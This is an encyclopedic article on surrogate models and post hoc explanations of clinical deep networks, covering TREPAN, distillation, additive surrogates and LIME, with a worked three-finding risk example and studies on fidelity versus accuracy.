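# Surrogate models and post hoc explanation of deep networks in clinical settings

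## What a surrogate explanation is

In machine learning, a surrogate model is a simple model fitted to the outputs of a more complicated one so that people can read it as an explanation of the complicated model. The surrogate might be a small decision tree, a short list of rules or a weighted sum of a few findings. The complicated model, called the original model or the black box, usually estimates a risk or a diagnosis in medical settings. It is often a deep network, a program that computes an output from its inputs through several layers of arithmetic, using numerical settings called weights that a computer has adjusted on past cases. A surrogate model is different from a surrogate endpoint in a drug trial, such as blood pressure standing in for stroke, and from an engineer's surrogate or emulator, a fast substitute for a slow simulation, as discussed in *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable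 Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025).

### What goes in and what comes out

Whenever staff record a ward patient's heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature, the DeepCARS network returns a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher risk of cardiac arrest within 24 hours. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, followed 35,627 general ward admissions at a Korean university hospital that had set the alert at a score of 95. The score reached that threshold at least once in 2,906 of those admissions. The output is a single number, and many different combinations of the four vital signs can produce a 96.

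COMPOSER is a network that predicts sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) from laboratory values, vital signs, age, sex, other illnesses and current medicines. Every hour it scores the risk that sepsis will start within the next four hours. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes its use in two emergency departments in San Diego. The researchers set the alert threshold to catch 80% of cases, and earlier work had found that only about one alert in five was correct at that setting. A nurse who receives an alert therefore has good reason to ask what triggered it, so the alert shows the "top reasons" for the score. These are a kind of feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how much it contributed to one output.

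### Why the weights do not give the reason

The reason for a score is hard to read from the network that produces it, because the inputs pass through several layers of calculation. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, whose first module compresses the clinical values and the timing of the measurements into a shorter list of numbers. A second module compares that list with stored examples of septic and non-septic patients, and marks the case as indeterminate if it resembles neither. A further network then turns the list into a risk. By that stage, no single number represents the patient's heart rate. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, so a weight has no meaning apart from the weights before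 and after it.

*Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) demonstrates this with small networks trained on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. Liu and Yang took two networks of 105 weights, shuffled the order of the hidden units, and reversed the sign of everything entering and leaving half of them. This changed every weight but left every prediction the same. The hidden units use the tanh curve, for which tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so the two reversals cancel. Two networks can therefore have entirely different weights and give every patient the same risk, and a "reason" read off a particular weight in one would be missing from the other.

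Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) point out in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* that a network's weights hold a complete description of its behaviour, and frontier language models can now extract some of it. Given only a written protocol and the weights, Claude Opus 5.5 named the broken rule in 16 of 18 deliberately flawed networks that screen radiotherapy requests, though it cleared only two of five sound ones without being pressed for an answer. Network size limits this approach. In Liu and Yang's experiments, GPT-6 Astra recovered the relationships planted in networks of 353 weights in all 12 runs without tools, but became unreliable at 3,457 weights. Networks that read medical images commonly have millions of weights.

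The same model did much better with a calculator. In all 39 runs, it found the relationship the researchers had planted, even when the network had 38,401 weights. It did as well when the calculator returned only the network's predictions as when the calculator also held the weights. The patients were simulated and the networks were modest, so the result may not hold more widely. But it suggests that collecting and studying many of a network's predictions can reveal nearly as much as examining its weights, which is what a surrogate depends on.

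### Building a surrogate

A surrogate is one form of post hoc explanation, which is produced after training without changing the original model. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, contrast such explanations with models that people can read directly, and warn that post hoc explanations can be misleading, unstable or open to manipulation. Besides surrogates, they list feature attributions, similar past cases and counterfactuals, which state what would have had to differ for the output to change. Unlike these, a surrogate is itself a working model. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2021), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, note that a surrogate always contains enough information to compute an output for any input, whereas an attribution does not. That output may differ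 from the original model's, so the agreement between them has to be measured.

To build a surrogate, an analyst picks a set of cases, runs the original model on them, records its outputs and fits a simple model to predict those outputs. This differs little from ordinary training. In *ReasonX* (2026), a tool that answers queries about decision trees, the user explains a network by training the tree on the labels the network predicts instead of the true labels in the data. If the cases span the whole range of patients, the result is a global surrogate. To explain the network's prediction for one patient, the program generates a neighbourhood, a collection of altered copies of that patient's data, has the network label each copy, and fits the tree to the labelled copies. The result is a local surrogate, valid for that patient only. LIME, the best-known local method, uses a weighted linear model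 instead of a tree.

Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, write down the local version of the problem. With slightly simpler symbols the same expression covers both:

$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\ell\big(f(x),\, g(x)\big)\big] + \Omega(g)$$

Here f is the original model and x is one patient's data. G is the family of candidate simple models, say all decision trees with at most eight leaves, and g is one of them. The function ℓ measures the mismatch between the outputs of f and g for one patient, often as the squared difference. D determines which cases count and how heavily, and E is the average over them. Ω(g) is a penalty that grows with the complexity of g, for instance with its number of terms or leaves. The surrogate ĝ is the candidate with the lowest total.

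Building a surrogate requires judgement mostly in choosing D and Ω. Spreading D over all patients makes the surrogate global, but Yao and colleagues observe that this can smooth over differences in how the original model treats groups of patients. Concentrating D around one patient avoids this risk, but the surrogate then can't support conclusions about other patients.

A second study by the same Tianjin team, Liu and Yang (2026), *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, shows how much the penalty matters. They trained logistic regressions, boosted trees, additive models and neural networks with one or two hidden layers on data from a large stroke trial. GPT-6 Astra, which could only query the models, wrote surrogates that reproduced their outputs with a mean R² of 0.976, where R² is the share of variation that the surrogate reproduces and 1 is a perfect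 match. Those surrogates had a median of 128 terms, while an analyst's 42-term version reached an R² of 0.959. Liu and Yang concede that a clinician cannot read 128 terms at a glance, but 42 terms are also too many to read that quickly.

The neural networks were the hardest of the four to imitate. The language model's surrogates for them had a high mean R² of 0.941, but their average error was 0.269 on the log-odds scale. If the network gives a patient a 50% risk, an error of that size would make the surrogate's estimate about 57% or 43%.

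### Fidelity, accuracy and plausibility

Nothing in the objective refers to what happened to the patients. The surrogate's target is f(x), and a surrogate can score perfectly while f is wrong about everyone. This is why three properties need separate names:

- **Fidelity** is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the original model's outputs.
- **Accuracy** is how well a model's outputs, whether f's or g's, match what happened to patients.
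- **Plausibility** is how reasonable the explanation looks to a clinician.

A surrogate can be faithful to its network without being correct or plausible, as a case in the stroke study shows. Liu and Yang copied a neural network that predicted death or dependency and reversed the effect of a leg or foot deficit in the copy's output, so that a weak leg lowered the predicted risk. This changed the prediction for 75% of the training patients and shifted their predicted odds about fivefold on average. The language model's surrogates still had a mean R² of at least 0.923 for every neural network, including the altered copies. A good surrogate of this copy presents leg weakness as protective, which is wrong about stroke patients and absurd to a neurologist.

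A network can be accurate even when its explanations are neither faithful nor plausible. Suppose a software fault scrambled the "top reasons" in COMPOSER's alerts, so that a nurse saw a normal temperature given as the reason for a high score. The scores themselves would not change, so the network's AUROC in emergency departments would still be 0.938 to 0.945. AUROC is the chance that the network scores a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who does not.

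The dangerous case is an explanation that is only plausible, because nothing about it looks wrong. Nusrat and Nusrat recall that some chest X-ray classifiers learned to recognise a metal marker on the patient instead of the disease. If a hospital put that marker on every patient, such a classifier could report pneumonia in a healthy one, and the explanation could point to the base of the lung, where a radiologist would look first. The explanation would seem plausible even though the diagnosis was wrong and the classifier had not based it on the lung.

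In real systems, explanations can be plausible without being faithful even when no one has designed them to mislead. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) examined written explanations from clinical language models, which are not surrogates, and found that models could reach the correct answer while citing findings that had little influence on it. Only 19.2% of the 156 symptoms that the models cited had driven the answer. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compared ways of training image classifiers so that their explanations highlight the proper evidence. The training improved plausibility more consistently than fidelity, and one method made the classifier more robust against a misleading shortcut, but its explanations became less faithful.

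Similar accuracy does not show that one model is faithful to another. In the stroke study, the logistic regressions and the neural networks predicted outcomes about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.789 to 0.794. But the analyst's surrogate, which had a similar form to the logistic regression, missed on average 7.5% of the variation in the neural networks' outputs even when fitted directly to them. A faithful surrogate also reproduces whatever f has learned from chance patterns in its training data. Of 601 unexpected relationships that the language model identified in the unsabotaged models of all four kinds, 11% replicated in patients from later in the trial, compared with 6% for randomly chosen pairs of inputs.

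Definitions of fidelity vary somewhat. *Evaluating Explainability*, by Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (2025), defines it as agreement with the mechanisms inside the model. This is stricter than matching outputs, since two models can agree on every patient and compute the answer differently. The paper also proposes testing an explanation's plausibility first, and checking its fidelity only if it passes. This order seems backwards for finding faults. In the paper's own example, a classifier tells sick from healthy patients by information in the background of the image. A faithful explanation of that classifier highlights the background, so it would fail the plausibility test and be dropped, although it is the one explanation that exposes the problem.

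An implausible reading can be the most useful thing an explanation provides. Markus and colleagues cite a model of pneumonia risk in which asthma appeared to lower the chance of dying. People could read this model directly, without a surrogate, and its developers were able to spot and correct the error. The language researchers Jacovi and Goldberg, whose distinction *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) adopts, argue that evaluating plausibility requires human judgement, while evaluating fidelity does not. A computer can measure a surrogate's fidelity using only its outputs and those of the original model.

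### An example network

An invented network, small enough to check by hand, has the feature that gives simple surrogates the most trouble. It estimates the risk that a patient will deteriorate from three yes/no findings: raised lactate in the blood (L), low blood pressure (H) and age over 75 (A). Each finding is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The network's output is

$$f = 0.05 + 0.10L + 0.10H + 0.05A + 0.40LH$$

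A real network would hold this rule in its weights, and nobody would see the formula. There are eight possible patients, and we assume they are equally common to keep the arithmetic simple, although on a real ward raised lactate and low blood pressure tend to occur together.

| Raised lactate (L) | Low blood pressure (H) | Over 75 (A) | Risk f |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.05 |
| no | no | yes | 0.10 |
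| yes | no | no | 0.15 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.20 |
| no | yes | no | 0.15 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.20 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.65 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.70 |

Being over 75 adds 0.05 to the risk, whatever the patient's other findings. Raised lactate adds 0.10 when blood pressure is normal and 0.50 when it is low. Likewise, low blood pressure adds 0.10 when lactate is normal and 0.50 when it is raised. Together the two findings add 0.60, three times the sum of what each adds alone. The extra 0.40 comes from the interaction term LH, which is 1 only when both findings are present. Because of this interaction, no score that gives each finding a fixed number of points can reproduce all eight risks.

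## Imitating the whole network with trees, rules and additive models

A global surrogate is a single simple model that has to imitate the original model for all patients. The parts of the original's behavior that it fails to reproduce depend on the kind of simple model the analyst chooses, and the example network is small enough to work them out by hand.

### A line and a tree for the example network

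Suppose an analyst fits a linear formula to the network's risks for the eight patients by least squares, which means choosing the coefficients with the smallest average squared mismatch. The result is

$$g = -0.05 + 0.30L + 0.30H + 0.05A$$

The analyst also fits a tree that splits on lactate and then on blood pressure. The tree gives each patient the average risk that the network predicts for everyone with the same two findings.

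| Raised lactate, low blood pressure | Over 75 | Network | Linear surrogate | Tree surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | no | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.075 |
| neither | yes | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.075 |
| only one | no | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.175 |
| only one | yes | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.175 |
| both | no | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.675 |
| both | yes | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.675 |

The linear surrogate is off by 0.10 for every patient. It has no interaction term, so least squares replaces 0.40LH with the closest linear approximation, 0.20L + 0.20H − 0.10. Raised lactate therefore gets a coefficient of 0.30, which is halfway between its two true effects of 0.10 and 0.50 and wrong for every patient. The healthiest patient gets a negative risk, which is impossible. R² is still 0.82, because the mean squared error is only 0.01 and the network's risks have a variance of 0.0556.

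How often the linear surrogate and the network agree on decisions depends heavily on the alert threshold. If the ward raises an alert at a risk of 0.5, the two models give the same decision for all eight patients. At 0.22, they give different decisions for the four patients with exactly one of the two findings.

Fidelity also depends on the mix of patients. Suppose the two findings usually occur together, so that 40% of patients have both, 40% have neither, and 10% have each one alone. The network and the surrogate's three coefficients stay the same, but the intercept moves to 0.01 and R² rises to 0.92. The error falls to 0.04 for patients with both findings or neither, and rises to 0.16 for patients with only one. The average fit improves because patients with the larger error are now less common.

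The tree reaches an R² of 0.99 because it can put patients with both findings in a separate group, but it does not split on age. A clinician who read it would conclude that the network ignores age, even though being over 75 doubles the healthiest patient's risk from 0.05 to 0.10. The linear surrogate has a much lower R² but reproduces the age effect exactly.

### How TREPAN grows a tree

In the 1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced TREPAN, the best-known method for extracting a tree from a network. Many earlier methods needed a special network architecture or training procedure. TREPAN only feeds cases to the network and records the class it returns, so it works on any classifier. The networks in their experiments had at most one hidden layer, so they were not deep in the current sense.

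TREPAN first runs every training case through the network and replaces the recorded diagnosis with the network's classification. From then on, it treats the network's output as correct.

TREPAN then generates extra cases, because an ordinary tree algorithm runs short of data as the tree gets deeper. With about 270 training patients, four even splits leave around 17 in each branch, too few to choose a fifth split well. TREPAN tops up each branch to a fixed minimum, which was 1,000 cases in the first paper. Craven's doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), raised it to 10,000. The program draws a value for each input from the values seen in training, subject to the conditions on the path to that branch, so every patient generated in a branch for women with a normal exercise test is a woman with a normal exercise test. The network then classifies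 each generated case.

At each split, TREPAN searches for a question that separates the network's classes. The question can take the form "are at least m of these n conditions true?", for instance at least two of raised lactate, low blood pressure and age over 75. TREPAN starts with the single yes/no condition that most reduces uncertainty about the network's class, then tries adding conditions one at a time. With each addition, it either keeps m the same, which makes the test easier to pass, or raises m by one, which makes it harder. In the thesis version, an addition must also change the division of cases by more than chance would.

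Most tree algorithms finish one branch before starting the next. TREPAN expands whichever node N offers the largest possible gain in fidelity:

$$\text{priority}(N) = \text{reach}(N) \times \big(1 - \text{fidelity}(N)\big)$$

TREPAN first expands the node with the highest score, calculated as reach × (1 − fidelity). Reach is the share of cases that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those cases on which the tree agrees with the network. A node that receives 40% of cases with 95% agreement scores 0.02. A node that receives 10% of cases with 70% agreement scores 0.03, so TREPAN expands it first.

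The program makes a node a leaf when there is a high probability that nearly all cases there belong to one class. With the tolerances for that probability and proportion both set at 5%, as in the first paper, the formula in Craven's thesis requires 52 cases in a row with the same classification. The user also caps the size of the tree, at 15 questions in the first paper and 31 in the thesis. The thesis version sets aside some cases to measure fidelity as the tree grows, and returns the tree at the size where it agrees best with the network.

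### What the tests of TREPAN found

For their medical task, Craven and Shavlik used data on 303 patients from Cleveland, with 13 inputs each, to diagnose heart disease. The networks classified 84.5% of held-out patients correctly and the TREPAN trees 81.8%. C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree from the recorded diagnoses, reached 71.0%. The TREPAN trees gave the same diagnosis as their networks for 94.1% of patients and had about 12 questions each.

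That leaves about 18 patients on whom the tree and the network disagreed. Because there were only two possible diagnoses, exactly one model was right for each patient. The gap of 2.7 percentage points in accuracy therefore implies that the network was right for roughly 13 of these patients and the tree for roughly 5. A surrogate can fail to reproduce the network's output in the cases where the network is most useful.

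The thesis prints one of the heart-disease trees. Its first split classifies a patient as healthy if at least four of ten findings are present. These include being female, having no angina during exercise and having a normal resting electrocardiogram. They also include high fasting blood sugar, which is a sign of diabetes and would not normally suggest a healthy heart. The network may have learned this from chance patterns in a few hundred patients, or TREPAN may have added a condition that happened to improve the split. The tree alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but anyone with access to the network could test it by changing the blood sugar value and observing the output.

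Craven also removed parts of TREPAN one at a time to see which mattered. Fidelity on the heart data was clearly worse without the invented cases. It was also worse when the program drew inputs evenly from all possible values instead of imitating the training data. Expanding the best node first made little difference compared with growing the tree one level at a time.

In one test, on faults in telephone lines, the invented cases lowered fidelity from over 95% to 89.3%. Craven attributes this to TREPAN drawing each input almost independently when the telephone measurements depended on one another, which made many of the invented cases unrealistic. Clinical measurements also depend on one another. A program that draws them separately can invent patients whose diastolic blood pressure is above their systolic, and then use its limited number of questions to describe how the network treats them.

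### How much a readable tree can hold

The Cleveland result is one of the better ones. Elshawi, Al-Mallah and Sakr (2019), in *On the interpretability of machine learning-based model for predicting hypertension*, fitted surrogate trees to a random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees. The forest predicted which of 23,095 patients would develop high blood pressure after an exercise test, with an AUROC of 0.93. A surrogate tree three questions deep had an R² of only about 0.3, and adding a fourth level, which allows up to 16 leaves, raised it to 0.4. Such a tree is easy to read, but it leaves more than half of the variance in the forest's predictions unexplained.

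According to Vidal and Ferry, Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 that any random forest or set of boosted trees can in principle be turned into the smallest single tree that gives identical outputs. That tree can still be far too large to read. Even checking whether a given tree matches a given forest is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

*Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 ways to build a surrogate on 67 data sets and 11 simulations, again with random forests as the original models. For numerical outputs, SLIM matched the forest's predictions best overall. It grows a tree and fits a separate simple formula in each leaf. For the example network, one split on lactate gives 0.05 + 0.10H + 0.05A on one side and 0.15 + 0.50H + 0.05A on the other, which reproduces all eight risks.

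No method was best on every measure, and matching the forest's outputs did not guarantee using the same variables. In the simulated yes/no tasks, the method that came closest to the forest's use of variables selected the most typical tree in the forest. Mairhöfer and colleagues conclude that a surrogate's predictions, choice of variables and size have to be judged together. The example tree that ignores age would do very well on predictions and size.

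### Why scores carry more information than labels

TREPAN uses only the network's classifications. With a threshold of 0.5, the network in the example labels patients with both findings "high risk" and everyone else "low risk". Six patients with risks between 0.05 and 0.20 therefore all get the "low risk" label. A linear fit to the labels gives age a coefficient of exactly zero, because the age effect never moves a patient across the threshold. A linear fit to the scores recovers the true coefficient of 0.05.

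Distillation avoids this loss by training one model on another's output scores. *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (Liu, Wang and Matwin, 2018) gives the example of a picture labelled "dog". The network's scores might be 0.9 for dog, 0.1 for cat, one in a million for cow and one in a billion for car. Unlike the label, these scores show that the network gives cat a much higher score than car.

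A surrogate fitted to risks by squared error is barely penalized for confusing a risk of 1% with one of 0.1%, because the difference between them is so small. Many researchers therefore fit the surrogate to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where the same two risks are 2.3 units apart. Another option is to divide the network's final-layer values by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. A temperature of 5 turns the dog picture's scores into about 58%, 37%, 4% and 1%.

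Liu and colleagues used the log-odds approach to distil networks into ordinary decision trees. On handwritten digits and Connect 4 positions, these trees were about 1% to 5% more accurate than trees of the same depth trained on the true labels.

Medical data give another reason to train the imitation on the teacher's scores. A patient with a 20% risk of dying either dies or survives, so the record holds a 1 or a 0, not 0.20. A tree trained on a few hundred such records will fit chance differences in who died. The teacher's score is already an estimate of the risk, smoothed over similar patients, although the imitation also copies any mistakes in that estimate.

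### One curve for each input

An additive model is a compromise between a line and a tree. It gives each input a curve of its own and adds up the heights:

$$\hat F(x) = h_0 + h_1(x_1) + h_2(x_2) + \dots + h_p(x_p)$$

A curve for temperature can be high for both fever and hypothermia, which a single coefficient can't express. In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (2018), Tan, Caruana and colleagues fitted additive models with such curves to the log-odds from networks with two hidden layers of 512 units each. One of their data sets covered patients with pneumonia.

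On the pneumonia data, the additive surrogates had a root-mean-square difference from the network of 0.35 on the log-odds scale. If the network gives a patient a 10% risk, an error of that size would change it to about 14% or 7%. Three other methods of building a global explanation, including one that averages SHAP values, had errors of 0.43 to 0.47. All of these explanations predicted patient outcomes about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.819 to 0.823, so comparing their accuracy was almost no help in finding which one described the network best.

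Tan and colleagues also trained a network on blood oxygen and breathing rate after sorting both into a few clinical ranges, so its output could change only at the boundaries. They gave the surrogate the original continuous values, and its curves still showed steps at the right places. This is stronger evidence that the surrogate is faithful than a low average error, because the researchers knew beforehand what shape a faithful explanation should have.

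Additive surrogates still represent interactions poorly. When a surrogate has only single-input curves, those curves absorb part of any interaction and the rest is lost, as happened with the 0.40LH term in the example. Adding a term for a pair of inputs can capture their interaction, but the term is a surface, which is harder to read than a curve.

The choice of scale matters here too. In the example network, being over 75 adds 0.05 to everyone's risk, so age has no interactions on the probability scale. On the log-odds scale, age does interact with the other two findings, because being over 75 doubles the odds for the healthiest patient but raises them by only about a quarter for a patient with both findings. An additive surrogate fitted to log-odds would have to average these different effects.

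### Imitation in a children's intensive care unit

The best-known clinical use of distillation for explanation is in *Distilling Knowledge from Deep Networks with Applications to Healthcare Domain* (Che, Purushotham and colleagues, 2015). The study covered 398 children on ventilators at Children's Hospital Los Angeles, 80 of whom died within 60 days. Each child had 109 input values, including admission details and daily measurements over the first four days.

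The team trained several kinds of network to predict death, including an LSTM, which reads measurements in time order, and an autoencoder, which first learns to reconstruct its inputs from a noisy version of them. In some runs, they trained a logistic regression on the values from a network's last hidden layer and used its scores as the teacher. They then fitted boosted trees, which add together many small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, to each teacher's scores. For comparison, they also fitted single trees. They repeated five-fold cross-validation five times, training on four fifths of the children and testing on the rest.

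| Model | Fitted to | AUROC for death |
|---|---|---|
| Single tree | recorded outcomes | 0.597 |
| Boosted trees | recorded outcomes | 0.723 |
| Autoencoder with logistic regression | recorded outcomes | 0.746 |
| LSTM, the best network | recorded outcomes | 0.773 |
| Boosted trees, the best imitation | scores of the autoencoder with logistic regression | 0.779 |
| Single tree | the same scores | 0.699 |

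Che and colleagues concluded that their imitations performed as well as deep networks or better, but the results are too noisy to rank the top models. Each test group held about 16 deaths, and the standard deviation of the AUROC across groups was near 0.07, ten times the gap between the best imitation and the best network. The best imitation was also the highest of six, and picking the highest score tends to overstate performance. The evidence that imitating a network works better than learning from outcomes is more convincing, at least for boosted trees, because five of the six imitations beat the outcome-trained version by 0.03 or more.

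All of these figures measure accuracy. Che and colleagues did not report how closely any imitation matched its teacher, which a reader needs to know before treating it as an explanation. The accuracy results suggest a mismatch, since the best imitation had an AUROC of 0.779 and its teacher 0.746, whereas an exact copy would have scored the same as the teacher. The imitation may well be the better model, but to the extent that it is better, it does not explain how the network makes its predictions.

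The most important input also depended on the network being imitated. For the LSTM's imitation, it was the change in a measure of oxygen uptake on day 1. For the plain autoencoder's, it was the oxygenation index, which also accounts for ventilator pressure. These measures overlap, so a model can use one in place of another without losing much accuracy. In the best imitation, the top four inputs together accounted for under 14% of the total importance, so a short list of top features leaves out most of what the model relies on.

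The imitation is also hard to read because it consists of up to 100 trees with up to eight leaves each, and the prediction for one child is a sum over all of them. The single tree would be readable, at least if pruned, but its AUROC was 0.08 lower.

### Clinical distillation since then

*Interpretable Deep Models for ICU Outcome Prediction* (2017), a later version of the Los Angeles study, again presents boosted trees as models that clinicians can interpret. In practice, people have needed post hoc explanations to interpret the trees themselves. *Demystifying the Black Box*, a review of prediction models for neurological intensive care, lists feature importance and partial dependence plots (average effects of one input) among the techniques used for this. Other studies in the review's table skip the surrogate model and explain their networks with SHAP or counterfactuals.

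Some recent work aims for imitations small enough to trace by hand. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) distils networks into circuits of simple logical operations. In its medical example, a logic network for hepatitis C uses only four of 12 inputs and classifies 93.6% of test patients correctly. For one patient with the disease, the explanation is that alkaline phosphatase is above 40.62 units per litre while two other liver enzymes are below 55.09 and 36.33. Liver damage usually raises those two enzymes, so a specialist would find low values a strange reason for the diagnosis. A reader can follow every step of the calculation without being able to tell whether the rule reflects the disease or a quirk of the data.

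Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) extend surrogate modeling to language models in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*. In the stroke study described earlier, a language model wrote the surrogates.

### Why a faithful surrogate can predict badly

A surrogate can have high fidelity and still miss much of what makes the network accurate. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested this with a linear surrogate for a small network that predicted people's medical insurance costs. The surrogate matched the network's predictions with an R² of 0.92. Against the actual costs, the network had an R² of 0.87 and the surrogate only 0.67. The surrogate was also less accurate than a linear formula fitted directly to the costs, which reached 0.78.

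Some algebra shows why the direct fit wins. Let y be the true cost and f the network's prediction, so that the network's error is y − f. Fit three linear formulas by least squares on the same population: b to the true costs, g to the network's predictions (the surrogate), and h to the network's errors. Since y is the sum of f and the error, and least squares preserves sums, b = g + h. The surrogate's error is therefore

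$$y - g = (y - b) + h$$

The leftover y − b averages zero and is uncorrelated with every linear formula in the inputs, because otherwise b could be improved. When both sides are squared and averaged, the cross term vanishes:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-g)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(y-b)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[h^2\big]$$

The surrogate's mean squared error equals the direct fit's plus the mean square of the linear part of the network's error. It is therefore never lower than the direct fit's, and the two are equal only if the network's errors have no linear part.

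Suppose that raised lactate on its own is harmless, so the true risk is 0.05 + 0.10H + 0.05A + 0.40LH and the example network overstates the risk by 0.10 whenever lactate is raised. A linear fit to the true risks has a mean squared error of 0.010. The surrogate's error against the true risks is 0.015, because it reproduces the network's mistake about lactate, which adds 0.10² for half of the patients.

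Eshbaugh's numbers fit this formula less well. The direct fit beats the surrogate by 0.11 in R², so the linear part of the network's error should equal 11% of the variance in costs, but the network's entire error is only 13%. If the formula applied exactly, a simple linear correction would raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98, and it would be odd if training had not already produced that correction. More likely, some of the gap comes from how the models were fitted, or from testing them on different people from those they were fitted on. The algebra does predict that the direct fit will beat the surrogate, but the size of the gap here may not be typical.

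The rule also has limits, which explain why TREPAN and the Los Angeles imitations could beat models trained on outcomes. Within any class of models, the best possible direct fit is at least as accurate on its own population as a surrogate, but a few hundred patients are too few to find that fit. C4.5 had to learn from about 270 recorded diagnoses, while TREPAN could use the network's predictions for thousands of invented patients. Tree algorithms also choose one split at a time, so they can miss the best tree even with plenty of data. A surrogate from a richer class can also be more accurate than a direct fit from a simpler one. In Los Angeles, the best boosted-tree imitation had an AUROC of 0.779 for death, against 0.689 for a logistic regression trained on the outcomes.

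A change of population can also make a surrogate more accurate than the network it imitates. Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices, leaving out the areas with the highest and lowest incomes. The linear surrogate was clearly less accurate than the network in the middle range but more accurate in the highest-income areas, although its fidelity to the network was nearly the same in both, at an R² of about 0.65. The network had learned nonlinear relationships that did not hold in richer areas, and the surrogate was too simple to copy them.

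## Explaining one patient with a local linear model: LIME

The global linear surrogate for the example network gave raised lactate a coefficient of 0.30, which was wrong for every patient. A local surrogate can do better because it only has to match the network around one patient. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) builds one from a weighted linear formula. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME with a sketch of a model that predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare that list with what they know about the illness.

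### From a row of data to a few coefficients

A patient in a clinical table is a row of mixed values, such as a lactate of 3.1, a "yes" for diabetes and an age of 62. LIME first turns these values into on/off features. A yes/no feature is on when an altered copy of the row has the same answer as the patient. For a measurement, the LIME software by default splits the training values into quarters, and the feature is on when the copy's value falls in the same quarter as the patient's. Every feature is therefore on, coded as 1, in the patient's own row.

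The program then makes perturbations, which are altered copies of the patient, 5,000 of them by default. For each measurement it picks one of the four quarters at random and draws a value from inside it. For each yes/no finding it draws an answer at the rate seen in the training data. The original model scores every copy, and the program fits a linear formula to those scores, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the patient:

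$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here x is the patient's row, z is one altered copy, and z′ is that copy written as ones and zeros. The original model f scores the full copy z, while the surrogate g uses only z′. G is the set of linear formulas, each with an intercept and one coefficient per feature. D(x, z) is the distance between the patient and the copy, and for on/off features D² is the number of features that are off. The width σ controls how fast the weight π falls with distance. Ω(g) is zero if g uses at most K features and infinite otherwise.

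Trying every set of K features would take too long. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore choose K features with the lasso, a regression method that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refit the model to those K by least squares. The current software keeps ten features by default and fits them by ridge regression, which pulls all coefficients slightly towards zero. A clinician sees a bar for each feature. A bar of +0.12 beside "lactate above 2.5" means that copies in that range scored 0.12 higher than other copies, allowing for the other features.

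### The example patient at different widths

Take the patient with all three findings, whose risk is 0.70. Turning a feature off removes a finding, so the possible copies are the eight patients in the original table. Suppose the program draws all eight equally often. Each missing finding multiplies a copy's weight by exp(−1/σ²), which has the same effect as keeping each finding, independently of the others, with probability

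$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2}}$$

A very wide neighbourhood gives p = 0.5, and p approaches 1 as the neighbourhood narrows. The only part of the network that a linear formula can't copy is the interaction 0.40LH. Its product can be rewritten as

$$LH = pL + pH - p^2 + (L-p)(H-p)$$

The last product averages zero and is uncorrelated with L, H and A, so least squares leaves it out. What remains is the LIME surrogate:

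$$\hat{g} = (0.05 - 0.40p^2) + (0.10 + 0.40p)L + (0.10 + 0.40p)H + 0.05A$$

| Neighbourhood | σ | p | Coefficient for lactate | Coefficient for age | Surrogate's risk for this patient | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide | very large | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Software default | 1.84 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Narrower | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
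| Very narrow | near 0 | near 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.70 | near 1 |

The network and the patient are the same in every row. Only the width has changed, and the user sets it.

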